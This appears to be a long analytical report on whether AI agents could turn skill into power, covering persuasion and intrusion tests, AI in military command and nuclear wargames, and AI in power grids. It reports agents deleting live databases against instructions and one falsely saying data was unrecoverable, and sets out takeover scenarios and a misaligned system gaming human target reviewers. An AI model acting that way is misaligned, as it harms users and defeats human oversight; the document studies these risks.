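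An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests where this ability comes from. In 2025 they had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more effective, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more effective. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive models mainly offered a lot of information, some of it false. Withholding personal data would therefore not stop a model from being persuasive.

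The 2026 result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. It doesn't quite refute the prediction, because people who give to charity may be glad they did. Getting a bank clerk to break a rule is also harder than getting a stranger to donate, especially if the clerk has been warned and needs a colleague's approval.

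Computer intrusion tests more directly whether an agent can gain access that nobody gave it. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had finished it. In May it reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10.

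These numbers are for a network without active defenders. If the steps were independent and the model had only one try at each, a 30 percent success rate for the whole attack would mean that it got through each step about 96 percent of the time. Defenders who reduced that to 90 percent would cut the success rate for the whole attack to about 3 percent. Real attackers can retry and real defenders can react, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows why a small change in skill or defense can greatly change the chance that a long attack succeeds.

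AI help has shown the least impressive results in laboratory work. In a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks relevant to work with viruses. About half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it. The trial found no significant benefit from AI.

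So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The novices with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Newer models are also more skilled, which matters to developers who set danger thresholds for biology. The trial is good evidence that these older models could not simply replace practice in the lab, but much weaker evidence about models released since.

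### One genius or a whole society

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt that intelligence brings power. Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built, and very little from his own intelligence.

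An AI as clever as Alice would therefore need a place in society before it could do much. It might get the knowledge by reading the internet, and Grace thinks AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But they may lack legal rights, property and people's trust. If their owners keep what they earn, the AIs will not get richer by working more.

Grace also doubts that intelligence helps as much as people assume even within a society. By her rough figures, someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. She rejects the objection that humans are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much, because skill varies a great deal among people. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, a gap that may be as large as the one between an amateur and a program that moves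 at random.

The link between I.Q. and income is a weak guide to what an agent could achieve by working for years toward power, because many clever people care more about other things, such as mathematics, than about money. Grace's example of the Manhattan Project is more persuasive. About 100,000 people worked for several years to build the first atomic bombs, and the project still needed a great deal of labor and time after the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann should not be able to replace the whole project either.

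But there might be 100,000 such machines. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, which would be more like a state than a lone genius. Grace accepts this possibility. She thinks AIs with slightly more combined ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but AIs with the combined ability of a million human civilizations probably could. The outcome depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total, and how much of it serves their own goals rather than their owners'.

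This largely answers the argument from Alice, because the copies would have colleagues as well as books. But a state also has territory, factories and soldiers, which copies in a rented data center do not have.

### What slows down a country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took both sides of this seriously in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that might each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He then asked what would limit it, and listed five things:

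- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and machines take time to build.
- *The need for data.* Clever theorists can't replace a measurement that nobody has made.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits all take time to deal with.
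- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Slow experiments can limit how much a faster-thinking AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten years, six spent thinking and four waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the six years to about three weeks, but the project still takes just over four years. Thinking 1,000 times as fast saves less than three more weeks. Halving the wait for experiments would save two years.

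Amodei's forecast for biology reflects these delays. He expected AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a roughly tenfold speedup that is far smaller than one would expect from the number of copies. He also thought that AI would find ways around most of the limits over time, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer steps, and that only physical laws are absolute limits.

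Amodei's essay was mainly about the good that AI could do, and he assumed that an aligned AI would respect laws and avoid hurting people. A misaligned AI might skip the clinical trial, so constraints from humans, one item on the list, would slow it only where somebody enforced them.

### Where physical means still bind

Taken field by field, the evidence suggests that skill can replace staff and money much more easily than it can replace equipment.

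| Field | What skill can replace | What still binds |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Much of a team of specialists | A connection to the target, and defenders who react |
| Persuasion | Paid campaigners and personal files | Identity checks and second approvals |
| Scientific research | Scientists' thinking time | Measurements, materials and waiting |
| Laboratory work | Some expert advice | Practiced hands and equipment |
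| War | An army of one's own, if others will fight | Weapons, supplies and willing allies |
| Electricity and computer chips | Some design and planning | Power plants, factories and skilled workers |

The last row matters most for human extinction, since an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who supply its hardware. AI Impacts notes in a separate essay that the specialized chips AI runs on last only about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, and much of the know-how exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job.

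An AI could practice these skills before it attacked anyone, but the practice would be hard to hide. People have a good chance of noticing that an AI has started to manufacture semiconductors, even though they may not be able to tell whether it is lying about its goals. One reader complained that the essay lists obstacles but doesn't cover how a determined AI would get around them, and there may well be shortcuts. The argument also depends on the AI wanting to survive. It does little to rule out a smaller catastrophe, since an AI could do enormous damage while leaving the power stations and chip factories intact.

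An agent that lacks laboratories, factories or weapons might also get help from people who have them. The limits in the right-hand column hold only if those people check who is really asking and what the request is for.

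## Giving an AI control of military forces

An army already has most of what an AI agent would struggle to get through skill alone, including weapons, fuel, supplies and people who follow orders. A government that put an agent in charge of its army would give it all of these at once. How well the agent could use skill to make up for missing resources would then matter much less, because it would lack few of them. The government would still have to decide how much control to give, and that control could take several forms.

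### Four degrees of control

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Summarizes intelligence, proposes plans, predicts the enemy's response | Decide what to do and carry it out |
| Choosing targets | Picks out people, vehicles or buildings to attack | Check each target and attack it |
| Firing under human approval | Aims a weapon and fires it when a person agrees | Approve or refuse each attack |
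| Commanding forces | Decides where units go, what they attack and when | Set the aims, and intervene if they can |

How much control a system has doesn't determine how much damage it could do. The Phalanx gun on US warships can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without anyone's approval, but its range is only a mile or so. An AI that advises a president can't fire anything, but its advice could contribute to a nuclear war.

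Advice can also turn into something closer to command. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that officers who come to rely on an agent might carry out its proposals with very little thought. The agent would then effectively be in charge, even though nobody had changed its permissions.

### What armed forces use AI for

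Most of the known military uses of language models are advisory. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for members of Congress, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported US uses of Anthropic's Claude models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a June 2025 contract under which OpenAI would develop agents to help fight wars, combine intelligence and make decisions. Britain has tried out language models in military training, and China has made AI in military planning a national priority.

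Other AI systems help to choose targets. The Pentagon's Project Maven analyzes drone images and video and can identify possible targets by itself. A 2024 investigation by the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target independently. If the officers' account is right, human approval did little to correct the system's errors.

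Some drones in Ukraine operate under something close to a requirement for human approval before firing. An operator picks a target, and software steers the drone for the last stretch, even if jamming has cut the radio link. The operator has approved the attack but may no longer be able to call it off.

No government has publicly put an AI system in command of a whole force. But armed forces keep much of their work on military AI secret, so they may be doing more than the public record shows.

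### US policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to approve most of these weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews if the military need is urgent. The directive sets no fixed meaning for "appropriate", so a general who approves one mission in which a thousand drones pick their own targets might satisfy it.

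In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that called for much faster adoption of AI and for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of it. No US law forbids fully autonomous weapons as such. Under such a contract, the main limit on these weapons would be a Defense Department directive, which the department can rewrite.

Harris and Cho report that Anthropic asked the department for two exceptions in its contract, barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. Anthropic worried that even without misaligned goals, a system controlling weapons would endanger soldiers and civilians by making mistakes. This is also the main worry of people who think access to weapons is dangerous whatever the agent is like.

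The negotiations failed, and on February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

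In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, and 17 former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion before finding reasons for it, and that the ruling would discourage companies from building safeguards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary from mid-November, advised contractors that using Claude in government work still carried legal risk.

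According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The Department of War feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The court found this fear reasonable even though nobody had shown that Anthropic meant any harm.

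Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse unlawful orders because they worry about coups. The Pentagon also has good reason to worry about refusals, since soldiers' lives may depend on the system. One solution would be to agree in advance which orders a system must refuse and test that it refuses no others. But the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who gets to decide what those orders are.

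Anthropic's limits may not have restricted the military in any case. By May 2026 the Pentagon had arranged to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. If one of them accepts the terms that Anthropic refused, the military can use that company's AI for what Anthropic would not allow.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two nuclear-armed states are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons.

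In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision about using nuclear weapons. Congress included a similar statement of policy in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these statements lets one country inspect another's command systems.

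Inspectors might not be able to tell whether a military AI is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A country could therefore show its rivals exactly which model it used and still be unable to reassure them.

Most of the promises also concern the final decision, while AI could influence what comes before it. RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined this in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes its three routes from AI to nuclear use:

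- A government deliberately puts AI models into the chain of decisions.
- An AI system deceives the people who decide, either with political messages or with faked technical data.
- An AI system gains unauthorized control, most likely through computer networks and at a time when safeguards are weak.

A government that keeps its promise blocks much of the deliberate route but not deception, because a president who fully controls a decision can still believe a false report of an attack.

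### What happens when language models play the leader

Researchers have tested how language models behave in command by having them play national leaders. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, eight copies of a model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days and could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran 150 simulations, ten for each combination of five models and three scenarios.

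In the simulations, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear attacks made up about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of actions. Because each simulation included hundreds of actions, GPT-3.5's rate of 0.21 percent in the scenario that began peacefully amounted to 1.2 nuclear actions per simulated fortnight.

A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose nuclear attacks about 7 percent of the time. It once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." The version with that training had the same weapons but never chose a nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues point out that people can remove such training fairly easily.

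Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crises between two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. Both sides moved simultaneously. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

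At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing badly. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 percent of its games but never launched an all-out attack. Gemini deliberately chose one. GPT-5.2 seemed almost peaceful in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical weapons every time and won three quarters of its games. Testing it only without a deadline would have given a badly misleading picture of the model.

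GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war in two games without choosing it. Payne had built accidents into the games, so a nuclear action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into a more extreme one. In one of these two games, GPT-5.2 ordered several strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the accident rule turned them into a full nuclear exchange. Real wars have accidents too, so a commander with nuclear weapons can start a much larger war even when it intends only a limited strike.

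Jensen and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios about escalation and asked eight models to make a single choice among no escalation, conventional threats, conventional force, nuclear threats and nuclear use. They varied the country and the wording, and asked each model every question five times.

| Experiment | Models | Format | Nuclear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 simulations with eight countries each | From none to 0.2% of actions; about 7% for the untuned GPT-4 |
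| Payne | 3 | 21 two-player crises | Tactical use in 95% of games; one deliberate all-out attack |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | One choice per question | A threat or use in 8–23% of answers; use in at most 1.9% |

The gap between 1.9 percent and 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole games. If a model had a 1.9 percent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, and the decisions were independent, it would have about a 32 percent chance of choosing it at least once in 20 decisions.

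The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the rest. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead ended the game. Escalating also weakened both sides' forces, but neither side had to keep civilians alive to win. A player that held back therefore tended to lose, as GPT-5.2 did in the games without a deadline.

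The answers also changed for reasons that shouldn't matter. Models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In summarizing *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues note that some models recommend a nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese rather than English. A general couldn't rely on advice that depended so much on the wording of the question.

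### What the games fail to show

A model that plays a ruthless leader may be following its instructions. Payne's players received descriptions of their leader's personality, and one leader was dramatic and willing to take large risks. A model that launched missiles in that role may have no tendency to start wars when doing ordinary staff work. Likewise, a model that stays calm in a game might behave differently in a real war.

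It is also hard to know whether a model treats the situation as real. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but the models may still have produced something closer to fiction. Their training data includes a great deal of Cold War strategy and many stories in which nuclear crises go wrong.

The games leave out most of the people around a real leader, such as staff who might object to an order, allies who might call, and officers who might refuse to fire. Payne also didn't have humans play his game, so his results can't show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an earlier US–China war game without nuclear weapons, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

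The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often an AI commander would start a nuclear war. Their results change with the deadline, the wording and the language, which is much stronger evidence that current tests can't rule out an AI commander starting one.

### How much harm an armed AI could do

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated deaths from nuclear war. In their model, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, harvests fail and countries stop trading food.

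| War | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The figures for hunger are much less certain than those for direct deaths because they depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere. A 2018 study by Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos found that a war between India and Pakistan would send far less soot there than earlier work had estimated. Even if nobody starved, each of these wars would be a catastrophe, so an AI system that could launch a large nuclear arsenal could cause one.

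Human extinction would be much harder to bring about. Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND work, explains why in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by considering three possible means of extinction.

Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

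Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, more than enough to rebuild a population. But a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, and the AI would then have to hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves.

The team also considered industrial gases that warm the planet far more per ton than carbon dioxide does. An AI system could make Earth uninhabitable with a few hundred million tons of these gases, if it could have them made without anyone noticing.

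Vermeer thinks that to carry out any of these plans, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. An AI that commanded an army would already have much of the control it needed, and people used to following its orders might be easier to deceive. It would still have to aim at extinction and keep running after its own supplies collapsed.

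*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that a lasting loss of control would be enough to cause extinction. An AI that governed people could order some of them to kill the rest, as human governments have done in genocides, and it could take its time. This is a good objection to judging each weapon separately, and RAND also accepted that an attacker might combine them. However, the reply assumes the hardest part of the plan, which is that the AI has already taken control and people can't take it back.

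### Whether an AI could seize the weapons

If a capable AI agent will always acquire powers that nobody gave it, a government would gain little by refusing to arm AI. Nuclear arsenals are a hard test for that argument. Goldstein and Salib doubt that one country could easily use highly capable AI to disable another country's nuclear weapons (*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Lawfare, 2025).

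A nuclear missile can work with equipment much like that of the 1950s. The weapons aren't connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly. Many US warheads are on submarines hundreds of feet underwater, and once the sea has drowned out a submarine's engine noise, greater intelligence can't help an attacker hear it. The United States also divides its arsenal among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so an attacker would have to defeat all three.

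Goldstein and Salib ask about a state that wants to destroy weapons, not an AI that wants to fire them. Seizing a submarine's missiles would be harder than disabling them, because the crew would have to cooperate. But an AI that wanted a war might not need to seize any missiles. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI might be able to hack the systems that send launch orders, and a convincing false order or false warning could lead crews to fire the missiles themselves.

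They also suggest that a state that feared losing its arsenal to a rival's AI might let more officers launch weapons on their own authority. It might also build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone keeps sending it a signal to wait. Either step would make the arsenal harder to disable and an accidental war more likely. A dead hand would also let a machine control launches, which most nuclear states have promised to leave to people.

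### An army handed over willingly

A capable AI may not have to seize what it needs. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, governments hand over most of it to their AI systems. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, China is close behind, so American developers continue with a system that shows signs of misalignment.

The system is useful and well behaved, so officials come to depend on it. The American and Chinese governments each fear that the other will get ahead, so they let their AI systems direct a huge expansion of robot factories and new weapons. The two countries' systems then arrange a peace deal, and both governments adopt a joint successor that they believe will enforce it. By 2030 robots can run the economy without people. The AI releases biological weapons, and drones kill most of the survivors.

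The AI in this story meets all four of RAND's requirements. It has a goal that people obstruct, control of factories and weapons, officials who trust it, and machines that can maintain it. It doesn't have to break into a submarine, and nuclear weapons play little part. Goldstein and Salib's arguments about undersea noise don't apply here, because governments built the new forces and put the AI in charge of them.

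The scenario is a forecast written as a story, so it can show how such a transfer might happen but not how likely it is. It also depends heavily on people ignoring warnings and robots improving very quickly. If armies still needed human soldiers and mechanics in 2030, the AI would need people's help, and some of them might stop it.

### When the agent's goals matter more than its access

A system's goals matter least when people can check its reports. In September 1983, a Soviet warning computer reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, concluded that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. He could catch the error because that expectation did not come from the computer.

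Checking targets is harder when an AI system chooses many of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose it proposes 1,000 targets and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of ordinary mistakes lets one wrong target through. A misaligned system could learn which mistakes the reviewer tends to miss and propose 10 of those. If the reviewer catches only 20 percent of them, eight wrong targets get through. The increase comes from the system's goals, since its access and the number of wrong proposals are the same in both cases.

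People who approve each shot can prevent a catastrophe if they have time to think, information from a source other than the AI system, and the power to refuse. An officer who has 20 seconds to decide and only a screen that the system controls has almost none of these. The officer's sign-off would count as human approval, but in practice the system would choose whom to attack.

Once an AI system commands a large military force, it has enough access to cause a catastrophe. Preventing one then depends mostly on the system's reliability and goals. Reliability may matter more for preventing a nuclear war, which could start by mistake, but goals matter more for preventing extinction, since Vermeer's team concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

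People usually have to start trusting an AI's goals somewhere between letting it fire with human approval and letting it command forces, but this can happen much earlier when they have little time to decide. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and a president might have ten minutes or less to choose a response. If one AI system supplied all the information about the attack, the president would have to trust its goals even though it couldn't fire any weapons.

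## Giving an AI control of power grids and other infrastructure

A country can leave a missile unused for decades, but it needs its power grid constantly. Because people rely on infrastructure, it mostly harms them when it stops working, although a dam can also harm them by releasing its water, or a treatment plant by adding too much of a chemical. A grid failure hurts people mainly through the systems that depend on electricity. Water pumps and card readers stop working, and hospitals start using up their generator fuel.

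Limits on AI are harder to keep in infrastructure than in weapons. A government loses little from day to day by keeping AI away from missiles, while a utility that refuses AI gives up savings all year round. Shutdown is also less useful. An engineer can make a factory press safe by stopping it, but stopping a power grid causes the blackout everyone was trying to avoid. An agent running the grid would therefore be protected from shutdown if nobody could replace it, like the agent that handled the tax office's appeals.

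A rule that an AI must never cut the power would not be safe either, because a controller has to judge whether cutting the power or leaving it on would do more harm. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory study, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) point out that Californian utilities shut down lines in dry, windy weather because a damaged live line can start a wildfire.

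### What AI systems were running by 2026

Grid operators mainly use AI for advice. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that give human operators real-time recommendations. Argonne National Laboratory has built a research assistant called GridMind, and one of its developers says it does not replace operators.

In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro describes a group of AI agents that California's grid operator uses to review planned outages, in which a power plant or line is shut down for maintenance. Every night the agents check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and one agent watches critical outages as conditions change. Human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro works for OATI, which supplies the software, and does not report how often the agents miss a problem.

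AI systems that control equipment directly are rarer and usually much simpler than language models. Since 2018, Google has let an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centers. A separate control system checks each action against safety limits, and staff can take over at any time. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a controller that coordinates solar and battery equipment. According to Sandia Lab News, researchers tested it with real hardware attached to a simulated grid.

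Less is publicly known about the use of AI in water systems. Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water utility in South Carolina, told reporters in September 2026 that it would use agents to "execute multi-step processes autonomously", but it wouldn't say which processes, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. In the same month, New York's regulator ordered utilities to list every use of AI in their operations because it didn't know how widely they were using AI.

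Agents have more freedom in cloud computing, where companies rent computers and storage over the internet. Microsoft sells an agent that investigates faults in its customers' cloud systems, and customers can let it make repairs with or without approval. Visa and Mastercard have both introduced ways for an agent to shop with a customer's card, within limits the customer sets. This gives the agent access to one person's money, but not to the systems banks use to settle payments with each other.

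Official advice is stricter than some of this practice. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. According to the guidance, small predictive models are typically used close to the machinery, where they might spot a failing part, while language models are typically used in the business offices. Because language models can make things up, the guidance says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also advises operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

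The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also says that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure. Snow (2026) passed the guidance on to American water utilities through the water sector's security organization, but utilities don't have to follow it. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the US electricity sector and expect rules to fall behind the technology.

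### How the 2003 blackout spread

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. A US–Canadian task force traced the blackout to ordinary faults in Ohio, not an attack.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:31 p.m. | A power plant near Cleveland shut down, so the area had to import more electricity |
| 2:14 p.m. | Alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy failed without warning its operators |
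| 3:05–3:41 p.m. | Three high-voltage lines sagged into trees or shorted out, one after another |
| 3:39–4:08 p.m. | Sixteen smaller lines failed under the extra load |
| 4:06 p.m. | A protective device mistook heavy flow on another major line for a fault and disconnected it |
| 4:10–4:13 p.m. | Power surged around the Great Lakes, and hundreds of generators shut down |

When a power line fails, its electricity moves to the remaining lines, which get hotter and sag, making them more likely to fail too. Neighboring grid operators phoned FirstEnergy about the trouble, but its staff saw no alarms on their screens and didn't take the calls seriously enough. An AI assistant that summarized alarms and missed the important ones could mislead operators in the same way, even without access to any switches.

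The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the wider blackout, which eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts. That would have meant deliberately blacking out a few hundred thousand homes to keep the power on for everyone else. Once the final surge began, the collapse was over in about three minutes, and people could do almost nothing to stop it.

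Automatic equipment contained the blackout. Protective devices split the grid into pieces, and some, including most of New England, had enough generation to keep running. In western New York, a region supplied largely by hydroelectric plants stayed on, and engineers used it to restart the areas around it. Protective devices also disconnected most generators before they broke, so plants could start again once there was a grid to connect to. New York City had its power back in about 29 hours. Some other places waited up to four days, and Ontario had shortages for more than a week.

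In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent the same defective update to its customers' Windows computers and crashed about 8.5 million of them, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so computers that were off or disconnected during that time didn't crash. But many of the crashed computers couldn't download the repair, so technicians had to fix them by hand. It took six days to get about 97 percent working again.

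Stix and colleagues recommend that anyone who puts an AI system into critical infrastructure look beforehand for possible cascades, including those that pass through systems without AI. The 2003 blackout suggests how hard this is, since the task force needed months to reconstruct a cascade that had already happened.

### Accidents by agents with real access

AI agents have caused accidents by misusing access that people gave them, though on a much smaller scale. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had instructed the agent to change nothing without his approval, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back, but the restore function worked when he tried it. Replit responded by separating the databases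 that developers experiment on from those that customers use.

A worse accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a startup whose software runs car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its backups with a single command. The outage lasted about 30 hours. The company eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

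That agent's authority to delete the database is debatable. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the trouble started in a test environment, but a credential with broad permissions let the agent reach the live one. So the software allowed the deletion, although nobody at PocketOS had meant to allow it. The founder blamed the cloud provider's design more than the model. The provider kept backups on the same volume as the live data and let one command erase both without confirmation.

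Cloud providers have also had such accidents. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon coding agent had decided to delete and rebuild a system it was working on, causing a 13-hour outage of a cost-tracking service in part of China. Amazon blamed a person's mistake in setting up access, not the AI.

Other cases are smaller. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted, and then couldn't reverse the removal. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* recounts an AI security researcher's report that an agent began deleting her email and continued after she told it to stop. It also explains how such errors can build up. An agent's script fails, so the agent installs a missing component, which conflicts with another, and after several reasonable-looking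 repairs the agent decides to reinstall the whole system.

All of these are deviations on Stix and colleagues' severity scale, since none came near the upper boundary of $1.4 billion. Infrastructure failures that didn't involve AI have passed that figure. Estimates of what the 2003 blackout cost the United States range from about $4 billion to $10 billion. One command deleted everything PocketOS had, but it did little damage to the country because few people depended on PocketOS. The same mistake in a system shared by thousands of hospitals would be much more serious, even if the agent were no more skilled.

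We can't estimate from these cases how often agents make such mistakes. The cases are public mostly because a user complained or a reporter found out, and nobody has counted the agents that worked for months without an accident.

### How many people a long blackout could kill

The most alarming estimate is that a year-long blackout could kill 90 percent of Americans. It became well known through a 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which can damage electrical equipment. A congressman had read the figure in a novel and asked William Graham, who led a commission on the threat, whether it was realistic. Graham thought it was in the right range. He reasoned that the country's mostly rural economy had once supported about 30 million people, a tenth of the 2008 population.

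That calculation assumes that Americans would live as they did in the 19th century and get no help. But people would repair power plants, move food by truck and bring in supplies from abroad. The Electric Power Research Institute studied electromagnetic pulse in 2019 and expected it to cause blackouts across several states but damage few large transformers. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other major blackouts. Members of Graham's commission disputed the institute's assumptions. The utilities that fund the institute also have an interest in a reassuring answer, since they would have to pay for much of the protection.

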